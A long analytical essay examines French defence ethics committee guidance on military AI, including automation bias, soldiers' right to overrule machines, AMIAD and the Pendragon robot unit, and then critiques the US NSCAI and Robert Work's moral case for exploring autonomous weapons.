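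The 2022 opinion has five principles and 17 recommendations. It covers soldiers' own phones and watches as well as military equipment, partly because news on a private phone can reach an officer before the official report does and influence a decision. The 2025 opinion has nine principles and 12 guidelines, and its examples range from pilot training to targeting.

### A company connected by SCORPION

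The French army is replacing much of its armoured fleet under its SCORPION programme, which the committee mentioned in 2022 as one of the systems extending the use of digital tools. The new vehicles include the Griffon troop carrier and the Jaguar, a reconnaissance vehicle with a cannon and missiles. Common radios and a shared command system connect them, so each crew can see friendly vehicles and reported enemy positions on a map.

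Suppose a captain is leading about 15 of these vehicles towards a village. A Griffon crew on the left reports an enemy armoured vehicle in a farmyard. A symbol appears on the captain's screen, on the colonel's screen several kilometres behind, and in a Jaguar waiting behind a ridge. The Jaguar's crew cannot see the farmyard, but their missiles can reach it.

The company can now strike without sending anyone into the open. The committee regarded this kind of shared picture as a real advantage, but the Jaguar's crew would be firing at a symbol on a screen. The 2022 opinion also mentions that networks are more limited near soldiers on foot, who have to carry their equipment. The infantry nearest the farmyard may therefore get less digital information than officers far behind them, even though they have a better direct view of the farmyard.

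### How a network weakens control

The committee's first concern was that soldiers would trust a digital system's results too much and become less able to question them. It called this a "risk of legitimation", which is close to what researchers call automation bias. Automated functions can disrupt the checks soldiers normally use to catch errors, and soldiers' attention may wander. A network can make over-trust worse, because by the time the symbol reaches the Jaguar, the Griffon crew, the captain and the colonel all seem to have agreed with it, though they are all relying on the same detection.

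To counter this, the committee recommended exercises that expose soldiers to bias, information overload and a degraded network, so that they learn how the picture calculated by the system can differ from what they perceive. It also wanted engineers to assess a system's effects on behaviour, including reduced vigilance, from the research stage onwards, and to design for people and machines together from the start rather than leave soldiers to cope with a finished machine.

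Dependence is a separate problem, because soldiers may know that a system is failing and still be unable to manage without it. They may no longer want to take back control, or may doubt that they can handle a complex situation themselves. The remedy is regular training without the usual digital tools, which the committee called an operational and ethical requirement. The captain might rehearse the attack on the village with a paper map and voice radio. According to the Assemblée nationale's record, Pêcheur justified such training to members of parliament in December 2025 by saying that AI support will not always work, because the enemy will try to disrupt it.

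This is probably the easiest recommendation to carry out and to check. It works for tasks people once did by hand, such as finding a position or coordinating an attack, but helps much less with tasks that only a machine can do fast enough.

Soldiers who have too little or too much information can misunderstand what a digital system is doing, and so predict its behaviour wrongly. The committee also warned of "tunnelling", in which people concentrate on one source and miss the rest. It wanted each commander to receive the information relevant to that level of command, but this is difficult to enforce on a network, because a colonel who can see everything may be tempted to micromanage.

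The committee therefore recommended that the forces always weigh the benefit before a senior officer intervenes one or two levels down, but it did not forbid such intervention. Unlike the captain, a colonel may know that a neighbouring unit is about to enter the village. But the captain may have heard from a lieutenant on the spot that a family is sheltering in the farmhouse. If the colonel directly orders the Jaguar to fire, the order bypasses the people most likely to object. Officers can command this way even from a great distance. The 2022 opinion cites a recent demonstration over Polynesia in which the French air force showed that it could command strikes from mainland France.

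The committee also warned that soldiers who are far from the fighting and lack details from the ground may feel less involved in opening fire and fight with less humanity. It thought their sense of responsibility was especially likely to fade when a machine does "a lot" in their place, particularly in decision support. An officer who uses a decision support system can therefore formally make the choice but feel less that it was their own. As part of its response, the committee called for training that keeps soldiers involved in operations and teaches them to treat digital results with some detachment.

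Finally, the committee feared that faster reactions could gradually push people out of the process. Its recommendations do little to prevent this. Better training may speed up human decisions, but nobody can train a crew to check a target in half a second. The committee also described a decision cycle faster than the enemy's as a key to success, so it wanted the same speed that it feared would push people out. It did not take the matter further in 2022, and its 2025 opinion largely accepted that people would have to give up some tasks.

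### Testing the crew as well as the software

Engineers can test how often software detects a vehicle, but that test does not measure how well a crew will perform with the software. The committee recommended setting a guaranteed standard for the combined "human + machine" system and taking it into account in training and use.

Suppose the software finds 90 of 100 hidden vehicles and a crew working alone finds 70. Crew members who keep searching the rest of the image may find some of the ten that the software missed. If they check only the places the software marks, the crew and software together will find 90 at best. A test of the software alone would give the same score in both cases, so the army could not tell from it whether the crew was still searching the rest of the image.

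Machine learning finds correlations that often have no meaning for a person, so engineers may be unable to give an understandable reason for a result. The committee expected this to make soldiers distrust a system that helped to identify or destroy targets. In 2025 it asked for documents that would help designers, commanders and users understand how a system reaches its results, what data the designers used and who is responsible for what. It also said soldiers should learn to read these documents and to recognise when an AI function has become degraded or compromised.

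Guaranteeing the performance of the combined human-machine system would be expensive, since crews and software change and tired people perform differently from rested ones. The 2025 opinion calls for ergonomic studies under real operational conditions, including degraded ones, and for renewed checks when a system or its use changes. It sets no minimum level of performance, and calls for requirements proportionate to the expected benefits and risks. That flexibility is sensible for a translation app, but for targeting it leaves the ministry to decide what level of performance is acceptable.

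### The right to overrule the machine

Soldiers sometimes have to choose between a machine's result and their own assessment. In 2022, the committee called this dilemma common and said commanders should know about it. For example, a pilot may deliberately fly outside an aircraft's normal limits, or a soldier may know something that the machine's calculation left out.

The committee then recommended that commanders assess how much human error they are prepared to accept when a soldier's judgement contradicts a digital system. Some soldiers who overrule a machine will be wrong. If the captain holds fire because the vehicle in the farmyard looks like a tractor, but it is an armoured vehicle and kills two French soldiers, the army has to decide how to treat that mistake. Officers who expect punishment for every such error will learn to follow the system's advice over their own judgement.

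Digital records increase the pressure, because investigators can use session logs to ask whether a soldier would have avoided an error by following the machine or by ignoring it. The committee recommended that unconditional transparency should not be a goal in itself. This could protect soldiers from being judged unfairly in hindsight, but a family that lost someone in the farmhouse would have good reason to want the same logs. The committee also said that using a digital tool, willingly or not, cannot relieve anyone of responsibility for violating the law of armed conflict.

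The 2025 opinion goes beyond this tolerance of error by stating that operators and commanders "must retain the right" to decide differently from an AI system, drawing on their experience, intuition, view of the situation or discussions with colleagues. The committee considered their doubts legitimate when the system's result conflicted with their intuition and reasoning, and said they should then make the necessary checks whenever possible.

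This right protects the captain who refuses to fire at the tractor. It also protects an officer who doubts a system's estimate that a missile would probably injure people in the farmhouse, and fires anyway. Because the right protects the officer's judgement in both cases, it restrains force only when the officer is more cautious than the system. International humanitarian law still limits both choices.

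In 2025 the committee did not repeat its 2022 recommendation about acceptable human error, but the two opinions should be read together on this point, because an officer can rely on a right to disagree only if it still applies after an honest mistake. Neither opinion explains how a disciplinary board or a court should treat an officer who reasonably overruled a machine that was right.

### Who accepts the risk

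In 2025 the committee wrote that an AI system's purpose is to inform decisions, and that evaluating risks and deciding whether to accept them "must remain human prerogatives".

The distinction is useful because a calculation cannot settle what risk is acceptable. Software might estimate a one-in-twenty chance that a missile aimed at the farmyard would kill a civilian. An officer still has to decide whether to believe the estimate and whether the military advantage justifies that risk. The committee wanted people to evaluate the risk as well as make the final choice, so an officer who approved the strike after only reading the figure would not have done what it asked.

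The same opinion lists possible uses that are harder to reconcile with this principle, including "targeting support, or even targeting" and combat decision support "or even combat decision-making". The committee gave only modest examples, such as software that improves estimates of collateral damage, and did not explain when a system might go beyond support. The most likely explanation is that commanders may delegate certain decisions after accepting the risk. In that case, the human prerogative applies to the decision to delegate, but not necessarily to each shot.

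Other passages support this interpretation. The committee said the level of delegation should depend on a full assessment of the weapon system's environment and the operational context, including the intensity of the fighting. Decisions should be made at the appropriate level of command, and whoever makes them must report to a higher authority.

### Automation that commanders can adjust

The committee accepted that some situations are too fast or complex for people to handle every task. It named high-intensity combat, enemy automated systems and saturation attacks, in which an enemy sends more weapons than the defenders can handle at once. In such situations, the committee said, AI should let commanders and their delegates adjust how automated certain functions are. For example, software might only suggest targets to an air-defence crew on a quiet day, but might also assign weapons to those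 targets during a heavy attack.

This approach is more realistic than a single rule for all circumstances. It lets commanders keep people closely involved when there is time, and the committee recognised that fatigue, stress and skill affect how much human control is enough. But the 2025 opinion set no upper limit on automation. The limits on lethal weapons come from the committee's 2021 opinion, whose mission framework would still apply to any partially autonomous lethal weapon system (PALWS).

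The committee also wanted decision support tools to be reliable enough to propose "instinctive solutions" when a commander is mentally overloaded. An overloaded commander needs good advice but is least able to question it, so the right to doubt is hardest to exercise in the situations where the committee wanted these tools to help.

When José Gonzalez asked about AI that outpaces soldiers, Pêcheur said that human responsibility would depend on strict subordination to the commander's assessment and a duty to report, according to the Assemblée nationale. He said a "red button" would not be enough, because the pace of operations would not always allow its use. He added that AI technologies must never exceed the framework for which people had programmed them.

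His answer places much of human control before the fighting, when commanders set the limits, and after it, when they account for what happened. This may be the only kind of human control possible against very fast weapons, but it does little for a soldier who realises during an attack that the limits were wrong.

### Research without prohibitions

The committee put hardly any restrictions on research. It wrote that the purpose and scope of research programmes must remain open "without stipulating any prohibitions" because, much as it had argued in 2021, French forces need to know what an enemy could use. Researchers must still act responsibly and think about where their results could lead.

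This is looser than the committee's earlier advice. Its six prohibitions on augmentation also applied to researchers, and in 2021 it wanted a strict ethical framework for research into autonomy in weapons. One explanation is that AI research is less specific to one use, since a method for detecting vehicles could help a rescue team or guide a missile. The committee also feared that heavy European regulation could leave the French forces with only "AI developed by others". The European Union's AI Act exempts military systems, but the committee worried about the Act's long-term effect on the civilian research and industry from which those systems come.

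If no research subject is prohibited, the only restraint is the later decision whether to use the results, and a government losing a war would make that decision under pressure.

### A drone swarm approaching a base

All these commitments are hard to keep at once, for example during an attack by small drones. The 2022 opinion cites a possible attack on a strategic position by a swarm of armed drones, perhaps sent by a terrorist group, as a reason to build advanced computing into combat systems.

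Suppose 40 drones fly towards a French base at 100 kilometres an hour, and radar detects them five kilometres away. The first will arrive in three minutes. If an officer needs ten seconds to check each drone and approve a shot, there is time for 18 decisions, so 22 drones get through even if every shot hits.

The base commander has foreseen this and set a higher level of automation. Once more than ten drones appear, the guns may fire without individual approval at any small object that approaches through a defined sector and does not identify itself. The committee's guideline on adjustable automation seems to allow this. The commander accepted the risk when choosing the sector and the rule, so in that sense a human is still responsible for it.

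Then a sergeant notices that one of the objects is flying more slowly than the others, and remembers that a nearby hospital receives blood samples by drone. Under the 2025 opinion, her doubt is legitimate and she should check it if she can. Calling the hospital might take a minute. If she stops the guns for that long, several armed drones may reach the barracks. If she lets the guns keep firing, they may shoot down a drone carrying blood samples before anyone answers.

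She needs a way to stop the guns from firing at one object while they keep firing at the others. Engineers could build such a control, and it would let her act on her right to disagree. The committee did not specifically ask for one, though its call to adjust the automation of "certain functions" leaves room for it. A master switch would be much less useful, because turning off all the guns would endanger everyone at the base.

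The committee wrote that circumstances determine how much automation is acceptable. In war the enemy creates many of those circumstances, so it also has some influence over how much human control remains. An attacker who learns that the guns fire automatically against more than ten drones can send 11 and fly them close to civilian aircraft. Commanders would need to keep their thresholds secret, vary them and close the sector to civilian traffic where they could.

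Training in degraded conditions would help the crew recognise a failure and move people into shelter, but they still couldn't shoot down 40 drones by hand. To prepare for the attack, French engineers might also have to build their own swarm, which the committee's advice on research would allow. France would then have a working offensive swarm, and only its rules on use would stop the army from launching it.

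Automation is fairly easy to defend in this case, because the targets carry no people and delay could kill the soldiers inside the base. The main danger is to passing aircraft and to people who could be hit by falling debris. But the committee also accepted automation in high-intensity combat in general, which could include the SCORPION company's attack on the village. There the targets have crews, and families may be nearby. The 2025 opinion would be stronger if it separated defence against unmanned weapons from attacks on places where people live.

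### AMIAD and the move into service

The ministry created its defence AI agency, AMIAD, on 1 May 2024. The agency's job is to turn experiments into reliable systems that the forces can use, according to *AMIAD, une agence clé pour l'IA de défense* (2026), published by AASSDN, an association of former members of the French defence special services. AMIAD's slide presentation *Défense et IA* (2024) summarised the mission as putting AI into production. The agency aimed for 300 staff by 2026, with its technical centre at Bruz in Brittany and its research centre at Palaiseau, near Paris.

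Sébastien Lecornu, then armed forces minister, opened the Palaiseau centre in March 2025 and announced €15 million of investment, according to the Ministère des Armées' *Inauguration par le ministre des Armées du pôle recherche* (2025). A ministerial instruction of September 2024 had already made one of AMIAD's deputy directors responsible for monitoring new technology and keeping its research and partnerships consistent. In June 2026 Lecornu's successor, Catherine Vautrin, opened a new building at Bruz. AASSDN's *L'IA de défense désignée comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité* reproduced the ministry's announcement that defence AI was now an essential security interest and that the ministry had to control it from design to deployment.

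DeMAIA (AI-assisted detection of military vehicles) is the lookout aid that draws red rectangles for Griffon crews. AMIAD has built it into the observation systems of SCORPION vehicles, according to the Ministère des Armées' *Sommet pour l'action sur l'IA*, a dossier for the Paris AI summit. The first detection in the farmyard could therefore come from software, then spread through the network as a symbol. The risk of over-trust would depend heavily on whether the next crew can tell that the detection came from DeMAIA and not from a person.

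The committee described several other AMIAD tools in 2025. "Oreille d'or" (golden ear) sorts large amounts of underwater and other acoustic data so that operators can concentrate on the important sounds. Another system translates speech on a smartphone without a network connection, and a third identifies spare parts from photographs. A mistake about a spare part wastes time, but a mistranslation at a checkpoint could get someone killed, even though few people would think of a translation app as part of a weapon.

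The Ministère des Armées announced that it had also launched a generative AI platform with several services, using computing power on its internal network and AMIAD's expertise. In December 2025 the ministry signed a three-year framework agreement with the French company Mistral AI, and AMIAD oversees the agreement. Army Recognition reported in *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making* that the agreement would speed up data analysis, staff work and operational decisions.

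The partnership extends beyond office work and includes research on robotics, automation, embedded systems and models that handle several kinds of data, according to Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026). *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »* (Thierry, 2026), an interview with AMIAD's technical deputy director, Alain Droniou, reports that its uses include drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and controlling a robotic unit called Pendragon. Droniou also discussed Arcadia, a command and control system, and how the agency reconciles AI in operations with humanitarian law.

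Using a French supplier addresses the committee's fear of depending on AI developed abroad, but not its concern about explanations. A language model can generate a fluent explanation for a plan that doesn't reflect how it produced the plan. Staff officers could easily find such an explanation more persuasive than a red rectangle.

In February 2026, AMIAD also agreed with ENSTA, a French engineering school, to create a joint laboratory for AI in robots and drones, according to Theatrum Belli's *Création d'un laboratoire dédié à l'IA et de la robotique*.

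### Pendragon and the first robotic units

Pendragon will be a harder test of the committee's advice than DeMAIA. By summer 2027, the army plans to have a unit of about 10 to 15 ground robots and 60 drones, which a small group of soldiers will coordinate through an AI command system. According to ANKASAM's *France to establish its first combat robot unit by summer 2027*, which relayed a report in Le Point, the robots would carry ammunition and supplies, some would have machine guns or heat-seeking missiles, and the drones would scout and strike.

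Trials have been under way since at least January 2026, when the army began testing Hermione, a hydrogen-powered ground vehicle, at Saint-Cyr Coëtquidan, according to Army Recognition's *French Army tests hydrogen-powered Hermione UGV*. At a presentation in July, the army called Pendragon "the next move" and not a copy of what Ukraine was doing, according to Boursorama's *Programme Pendragon* (2026).

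The Ministère des Armées' press note *Déplacement de Catherine Vautrin, ministre des Armées et des Anciens combattants* (2026) described Pendragon as an "autonomous combat unit", although press coverage in November 2025 had reported that only humans would decide to fire. The OECD's *French Army Develops Autonomous AI Combat Robots, Raising Future Risks* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, cited that assurance but still classed the project as a hazard because AI would navigate and coordinate the machines in combat.

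The assurance could mean different things in practice. If soldiers check each target and approve each shot, they may receive more requests than they can judge, with some 70 machines reporting at once. They would then have the same problem as the officer defending the base, but while attacking. If they instead approve a zone and a type of target, the robots can act quickly, but the unit begins to resemble a group of PALWS. The number of soldiers per armed machine may matter as much as the assurance itself, because it determines how much time soldiers have to question a decision to fire.

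Other French robots raise fewer difficulties because they can reduce soldiers' exposure to danger without taking part in choosing a target. At the Eurosatory arms fair in June 2026, the army displayed Furious, a ground robot that the procurement agency, the army and Safran are using to test mapping and the ability to follow infantry on foot, according to Army Recognition's *France Advances Furious Ground Robot with Autonomous Mapping and Infantry Following Tests*. In November the army tried out a robot that engineers designed in a year to carry equipment and help with maintenance, as Boero (2026) reports in *L'armée de Terre teste un génial robot terrestre conçu en un an*.

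### Pressure from parliament in both directions

Some members of parliament think the forces are moving too slowly. In July 2026 the senators Le Gleut, Conway-Mouret and Blanc (2026) reported that France was not ready for a war of robots and called for robotisation to become the backbone of its forces. They pointed out that AI was shortening decision cycles and making systems more autonomous. They also cited President Zelensky's announcement in April that Ukraine had, for the first time, won a battle using only robotic systems.

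*Amendement n° DN346*, submitted in the Assemblée nationale, sought to name robotic combat systems among the priorities of the updated military programming bill. According to its text, the bill's table of capabilities already included Pendragon, but the amendment's supporters wanted a clearer commitment and an industry able to meet the army's needs.

These arguments make it harder to preserve time for human judgement. An army that adopts robots to match an enemy's speed will be at a disadvantage if it slows them down so that an officer can check a result. The committee's advice allows a large robotic force but requires people who understand the machines, can work without them and feel able to disagree, and training them takes longer than buying robots.

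Other deputies raised the opposite concern in the Assemblée nationale's June 2026 report on a treaty banning some autonomous weapons. The report argued that the degree of autonomy was not the only issue, and objected to the very possibility of letting a machine judge whether a person should live or die.

*Amendement n° AE10* (Lecoq, 2026) proposed changing the deputies' definition of a lethal autonomous weapon from one that acts without a human user intervening to one that acts without "meaningful" human intervention. The change bears directly on over-trust, because a soldier who approved every target in half a second could keep a system outside the original definition, but that approval might not count under Lecoq's. Nobody moved this amendment or Lecoq's other one.

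## The American argument that AI weapons are a moral imperative

France's Defence Ethics Committee put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to give a weapon more autonomy. In January 2021 Robert Work, vice-chairman of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), suggested that refusing to explore autonomous weapons could itself be wrong, because they might make fewer mistakes than soldiers do. His argument relies on then unproven factual claims and unstated moral assumptions.

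### What Work said

The NSCAI commissioners met online on 25 and 26 January, for three hours each day, to debate their draft final report (NSCAI, *Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting*, 2021). Work said autonomous weapons were expected to misidentify fewer targets than people do, and so reduce casualties, according to the Reuters report *U.S. commission cites 'moral imperative' to explore AI weapons* (Dastin and Dave, 2021). "It is a moral imperative to at least pursue this hypothesis," he said.

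The reporters quoted only that last sentence. Their paraphrase refers to what people expect, which sounds more confident than "hypothesis", so it is hard to tell how likely Work thought the benefit was.

He had been more reserved as deputy defence secretary. In 2017 he ruled out designing weapons "that decide what target to hit", according to Breaking Defense (2017). Breaking Defense's *Campaign To Stop Killer Robots ‘Unethical’ & ‘Immoral’* (2019) reports a later speech in which he accused the campaign of accepting more deaths among American troops and civilians to prevent a weapon that did not exist and might never exist. He thought its proposed ban was so broad that it would also stop AI from helping analysts, artillery crews and pilots to identify targets.

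Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, replied that Work had misunderstood. The treaty she wanted would require meaningful human control over the use of force, which would in effect prohibit only fully autonomous weapons. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who supports a ban, thought it unreasonable to call campaigners immoral for disagreeing about how likely misuse was. He suggested that Work propose treaty language that would allow the beneficial uses but prevent cheap drone swarms from becoming weapons of mass destruction.

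The commissioners had jointly claimed an "ethical imperative to accelerate the fielding" of safe and reliable AI systems that demonstrably protect people and make warfare more discriminating. Breaking Defense's *DoD Should Consider Truly Autonomous Weapons* quotes this from their 2019 interim report. The claim goes further than Work's remark, since fielding a system means putting it into service. But it concerned military AI in general, and only systems already shown to meet those conditions.

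### From the draft to the final report

The commissioners voted unanimously for the final report, according to the BBC's *Biden urged to back AI weapons to counter China and Russia threats*, and released it on 1 March 2021. Its chapter on weapons, NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, contains the same four judgments as NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021). The phrase "moral imperative" appears in neither version of the chapter.

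Most of the changes made the text more cautious. In the draft, the commissioners wrote that accurate target recognition "can reduce" misidentification, and in the final version that it has "the potential to reduce" it, which is closer to Work's hypothesis. They changed the statement that a global ban "is not" in the interest of the United States to "is not currently". They also stopped stating as a fact that China had developed autonomous weapons, and wrote instead that it was pursuing more autonomy and exporting armed drones with autonomous functions.

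The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) judged that properly designed and tested autonomous weapons can comply with international humanitarian law if a human commander or operator authorises their use. Once that person has authorised an attack on a target or group of targets, the weapon may complete it without further approval. The NSCAI wanted more frequent authorisation in a city, where conditions change quickly, than under water or in space. It rejected a rule requiring approval at each stage, because commanders might respond by using unguided weapons that cause more collateral damage. Weighing military advantage against harm to civilians remains the commander's responsibility.

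The French committee's mission framework also lets a weapon finish an authorised attack, but it requires fixed limits for every mission, whereas the American commissioners let the degree of human involvement vary with the circumstances.

Their second judgment was that the Pentagon's existing procedures, including Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, can produce safe, reliable and lawful systems. The commissioners supported this by describing the Pentagon's rules and reviews, but did not report how often its weapons had hit the wrong target. Their third judgment was that there is little evidence that competitors, particularly Russia and China, have equally rigorous procedures. The commissioners acknowledged that any such procedures were secret, so they were inferring a lack of care partly from the absence of published procedures.

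In the fourth judgment, they opposed a global ban on AI-enabled and autonomous weapons, but left room for narrower agreements on particular technologies if states could one day verify compliance.

A separate recommendation makes an exception for nuclear weapons. The commissioners wanted the United States to affirm publicly that only humans can authorise the use of these weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. They still thought that AI should help with early warning.

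### The argument in five steps

Neither Work nor the commission set out the moral argument in full, but it is possible to reconstruct it from his remark and their report:

1. Soldiers make mistakes in battle, and some of those mistakes kill civilians or friendly troops.
2. Autonomous weapons may make fewer such mistakes.
3. A state should reduce the number of people its forces wrongly kill.
4. Rival states would ignore a ban on autonomous weapons.
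5. The state should therefore develop autonomous weapons.

The claims about soldiers, machines and rivals are empirical. The only stated moral premise is the duty to reduce wrongful deaths, which hardly anyone disputes. Facts alone cannot settle the argument, however, because its conclusion also depends on two unstated moral assumptions. One is that a wrongful death is equally bad whether a person or a machine selected the victim. The other is that a state may use any means of reducing such deaths that the law of war does not forbid. Philosophical objections to autonomous weapons mostly concern these two assumptions.

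In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), published by the Washington think tank CNAS three months after the meeting, Work cited an analysis of Afghanistan which found that misidentification led to about half of the civilian casualties caused by American forces. He also described the USS Vincennes, a warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. Simultaneous threats had overloaded its commanders, and he thought better automated data handling might have prevented the disaster.

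The Vincennes case is a better argument for decision support systems than for autonomous weapons. The ship's commanders needed help interpreting their sensor data, and software could have provided it while leaving them the decision to fire. Autonomous weapons should therefore be compared with soldiers who have equally good software rather than with unaided soldiers.

Work's own paper supports this objection. He acknowledged that autonomous weapons carry a higher risk of unintended engagements than semi-autonomous ones, for which a person selects the target or group of targets before launch. Better target recognition can improve both kinds. Letting a weapon select targets offers an extra humanitarian benefit mainly when nobody can choose in time or when the enemy is jamming the radio link. Even then, a commander may be able to choose not to attack.

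### Arkin's robots and Strawser's pilots

Two academics had defended the main ideas more than a decade earlier. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can wait for more certainty before firing. It feels no fear or desire for revenge. It might also be less likely than a person to ignore information that contradicts what it expects, a failing Arkin illustrated with the Vincennes.

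Arkin proposed software called an ethical governor, which would check a robot's planned attack against constraints taken from the law of war and the rules of engagement, and block any attack that broke them. This could prevent a robot from shelling a hospital marked on its map. It would be much less useful if the sensors had misclassified a farmer as a fighter, because the governor would apply the rules for fighters to him. Arkin expected robots to behave better than human soldiers, though not perfectly, and he later supported a moratorium on deploying them until they could meet that standard.

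The philosopher Bradley Strawser gave a different reason in *Moral Predators* (2010), an article about remotely piloted drones. He argued that it is wrong to order people to risk death when a good end can be achieved without that risk. If a drone can carry out a justified mission as well as a crewed aircraft, the commander therefore ought to use the drone rather than risk a pilot's life.

Strawser's principle is harder to extend to autonomous weapons, although they can spare soldiers too. A remotely piloted drone already keeps its pilot out of danger, so letting the drone choose its own targets adds little protection unless the link is likely to fail. The principle also applies only if the safer method is just as good at sparing civilians, and for autonomous weapons that is the hypothesis Work wanted to test.

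### Investigating, developing and deploying

A state could have a duty to "pursue this hypothesis" by investigating autonomous weapons without having a duty to build them for service or use them in war. Similarly, a promising drug may create a duty to test it without creating a duty to prescribe it.

A duty to investigate requires only that the benefit be plausible and that the research itself do little harm. For example, investigators could identify the people in footage from a past conflict, and engineers could then show the same footage to soldiers and software and count the errors each made. The study would not require arming any system, and opponents of autonomous weapons could support it because it might confirm their doubts.

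A duty to develop the weapons also requires that the benefit be probable and that no less dangerous method offer the same improvement. The possibility of giving soldiers better software instead is a strong argument against a duty to develop autonomous weapons. A duty to deploy requires still stronger evidence, because tests must show that a particular weapon works where the forces intend to use it, against an enemy trying to deceive it.

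In practice these stages overlap. Footage from old battles cannot show how an enemy will adapt, so a convincing answer would require prototypes and field trials, and perhaps use in combat. Unlike patients in a drug trial, civilians in a war zone cannot consent to the testing of a weapon. A government that has spent billions on a prototype will also find it harder to accept a disappointing result.

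The Pentagon has held back an autonomous weapon at least once. According to Work's paper, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System was a small munition designed to fly up to 70 miles and then search 62 square miles for mobile missile launchers, or a larger area if the targets were closer. It passed its tests, but defence leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high.

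Others have made the stronger claims that Work avoided. In *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice*, Hammes treats as settled what Work had called a hypothesis, and writes that democratic nations have a moral imperative to "develop, field, and, if necessary, use" such weapons. Hammes is a research fellow at the US National Defense University, a government institution, but his view is not official policy.

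### Whether rivals would honour a ban

The commissioners opposed a treaty for several reasons. States had been discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition. Nobody could verify compliance, because inspectors would need access at short notice to the code inside other countries' weapons. Commitments from Russia or China "likely would be empty ones", so a ban would mainly restrain countries that obey international law. The commissioners also feared that the United States would find it harder to fight alongside any allies that joined the treaty.

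The evidence about rivals was suggestive but indirect. The NSCAI pointed out that Russia had used poorly performing ground robots in Syria, and that the Chinese manufacturer Ziyan advertised its Blowfish A3 drone as capable of autonomous lethal strikes. These examples show that both countries wanted such weapons when no treaty prohibited them, but they don't show that either would break a treaty it had signed. China's diplomatic position better supports the commission's case. In 2019, according to Breaking Defense, Beijing supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but reserved the right to develop and build them. A country that already had such weapons could break its promise not to use them as soon as a war began.

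The commissioners applied a different standard to nuclear launch. They conceded that nobody could verify a pledge to keep humans in charge of it, but still thought the pledge could be stabilising, because each country would have less reason to build a dangerous system if it believed the others had not built one. They could reasonably defend the difference by arguing that few leaders want a machine to start a nuclear war, whereas an autonomous drone offers an advantage worth cheating for. But this reasoning also implies that a lack of verification alone does not rule out a treaty.

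Cheating does not always make a ban worthless either. Syria used chemical weapons after joining the convention that prohibits them, but the United States still finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2023. However, chemical weapons are of limited use against well-equipped troops, so an army loses less by giving them up.

The claim that rivals would cheat on a ban does not support the humanitarian argument for autonomous weapons. If the weapons saved civilians, the United States would have a reason to want them even if every rival honoured a ban. The prospect of Russian or Chinese cheating would give it a military reason to build them even if they did not save civilians. Winning or deterring a war may be important, but the need to do so is not evidence that machines make fewer mistakes.

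Wareham told Dastin and Dave that the commission's emphasis on competing with China and Russia would only encourage arms races. After the final report appeared, the BBC reported that Noel Sharkey, a spokesman for the campaign, had called it "shocking and frightening" and predicted grave violations of international law. The commissioners' best reply is that they supported only weapons that pass tests and that a commander has authorised. But they also expected competition to push states towards fielding untested systems, and did not explain why that pressure would not affect the United States.

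### Someone to hold responsible

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that a war can be fought justly only if someone is responsible for the deaths it causes. He asked whom a court could fairly blame for a war crime committed by a machine sophisticated enough to choose its own targets for its own reasons. He argued that the programmers could not have predicted the choice and the commander did not order it. Blaming the machine would be pointless, because it cannot suffer and so cannot be punished. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

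Sara Van Goozen, a political philosopher at the University of York, raised the same problem in her reply to the commission. In Justice Everywhere's *What's the problem with killer robots?*, she warned that war crimes could go unpunished and that victims' families could go without compensation. She accepted that the commission's insistence on human judgement eased this worry somewhat.

Work answered that people must take responsibility for uncertainty, so an officer who launches a weapon whose behaviour is hard to predict is answerable for taking that risk. This argument works well for a munition with narrow limits, but it is less convincing for a machine that learns, because the officer may have no way of knowing how large the risk is. In that case, it would be better to conclude that the officer should not launch it.

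A more radical reply is that blame may not matter so much. If soldiers would wrongly kill ten people and machines five, insisting on having someone to punish would lead to five more deaths. The state could still pay compensation and withdraw the weapon. Sparrow could answer that the threat of punishment helps keep armies careful, so removing it might eventually cause deaths to rise again.

### The dignity of the people killed

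Some opponents would reject autonomous weapons even if the weapons made fewer mistakes than soldiers and someone was always held responsible for those mistakes. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, wrote in 2013 that machines without morality or mortality should not have the power of life and death over people. On this view, a soldier who decides to kill can at least recognise the victim as a human being, which a machine cannot do because it only processes patterns.

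Strawser himself later made a similar objection in a 2015 article with Duncan Purves and Ryan Jenkins. They argued that an autonomous weapon would act wrongly even if it always chose a lawful target, because it could not act for the right reasons. They compared such a weapon to a racist soldier who obeys all the rules but enlists to kill members of a group he hates.

Defenders of these weapons can reply that shells and landmines cannot recognise anyone's humanity either. A family sheltering from an air raid probably cares more about surviving than about what the attacker was thinking. A commander can also have good reasons for sending an autonomous weapon, just as an artillery officer can for firing a shell. These replies are strong against the claim that dignity always outweighs lives, but a shell differs from an autonomous weapon in one important way, because someone has chosen where the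 shell will land.

In a March 2021 article in Just Security setting out its position, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) pointed out that users of an autonomous weapon do not choose a specific target, so they do not know exactly whom or what it will hit, or when. Using Work's phrase, it suggested that there may be a moral imperative "to exclude autonomous weapons that target humans ...", but perhaps not one to replace human decision-makers.

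This is probably the most useful answer the commission received, because it rejects the weapons that worry critics most but leaves much of Work's case intact. Sensors can classify incoming missiles and submarines more easily than people, who can surrender or pick up a rifle. A ban limited to weapons that target people would still allow missile defence. But it would not protect the crew of an armoured vehicle or civilians nearby.

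### War at machine speed

An autonomous weapon could identify its targets correctly and still make a war worse. The NSCAI warned that AI will probably speed up warfare and leave less time for de-escalation. At the January meeting, a commissioner from Microsoft also warned about the pressure to build machines that react quickly.

Suppose two rival navies send out robotic patrol boats with orders to return fire. One boat's sensors mistake a flare for a shot. It fires, the other side's boats fire back, and several vessels are sinking before either admiral sees a report. Each later shot is aimed at a real attacker, so a count of misidentified targets would record only one mistake.

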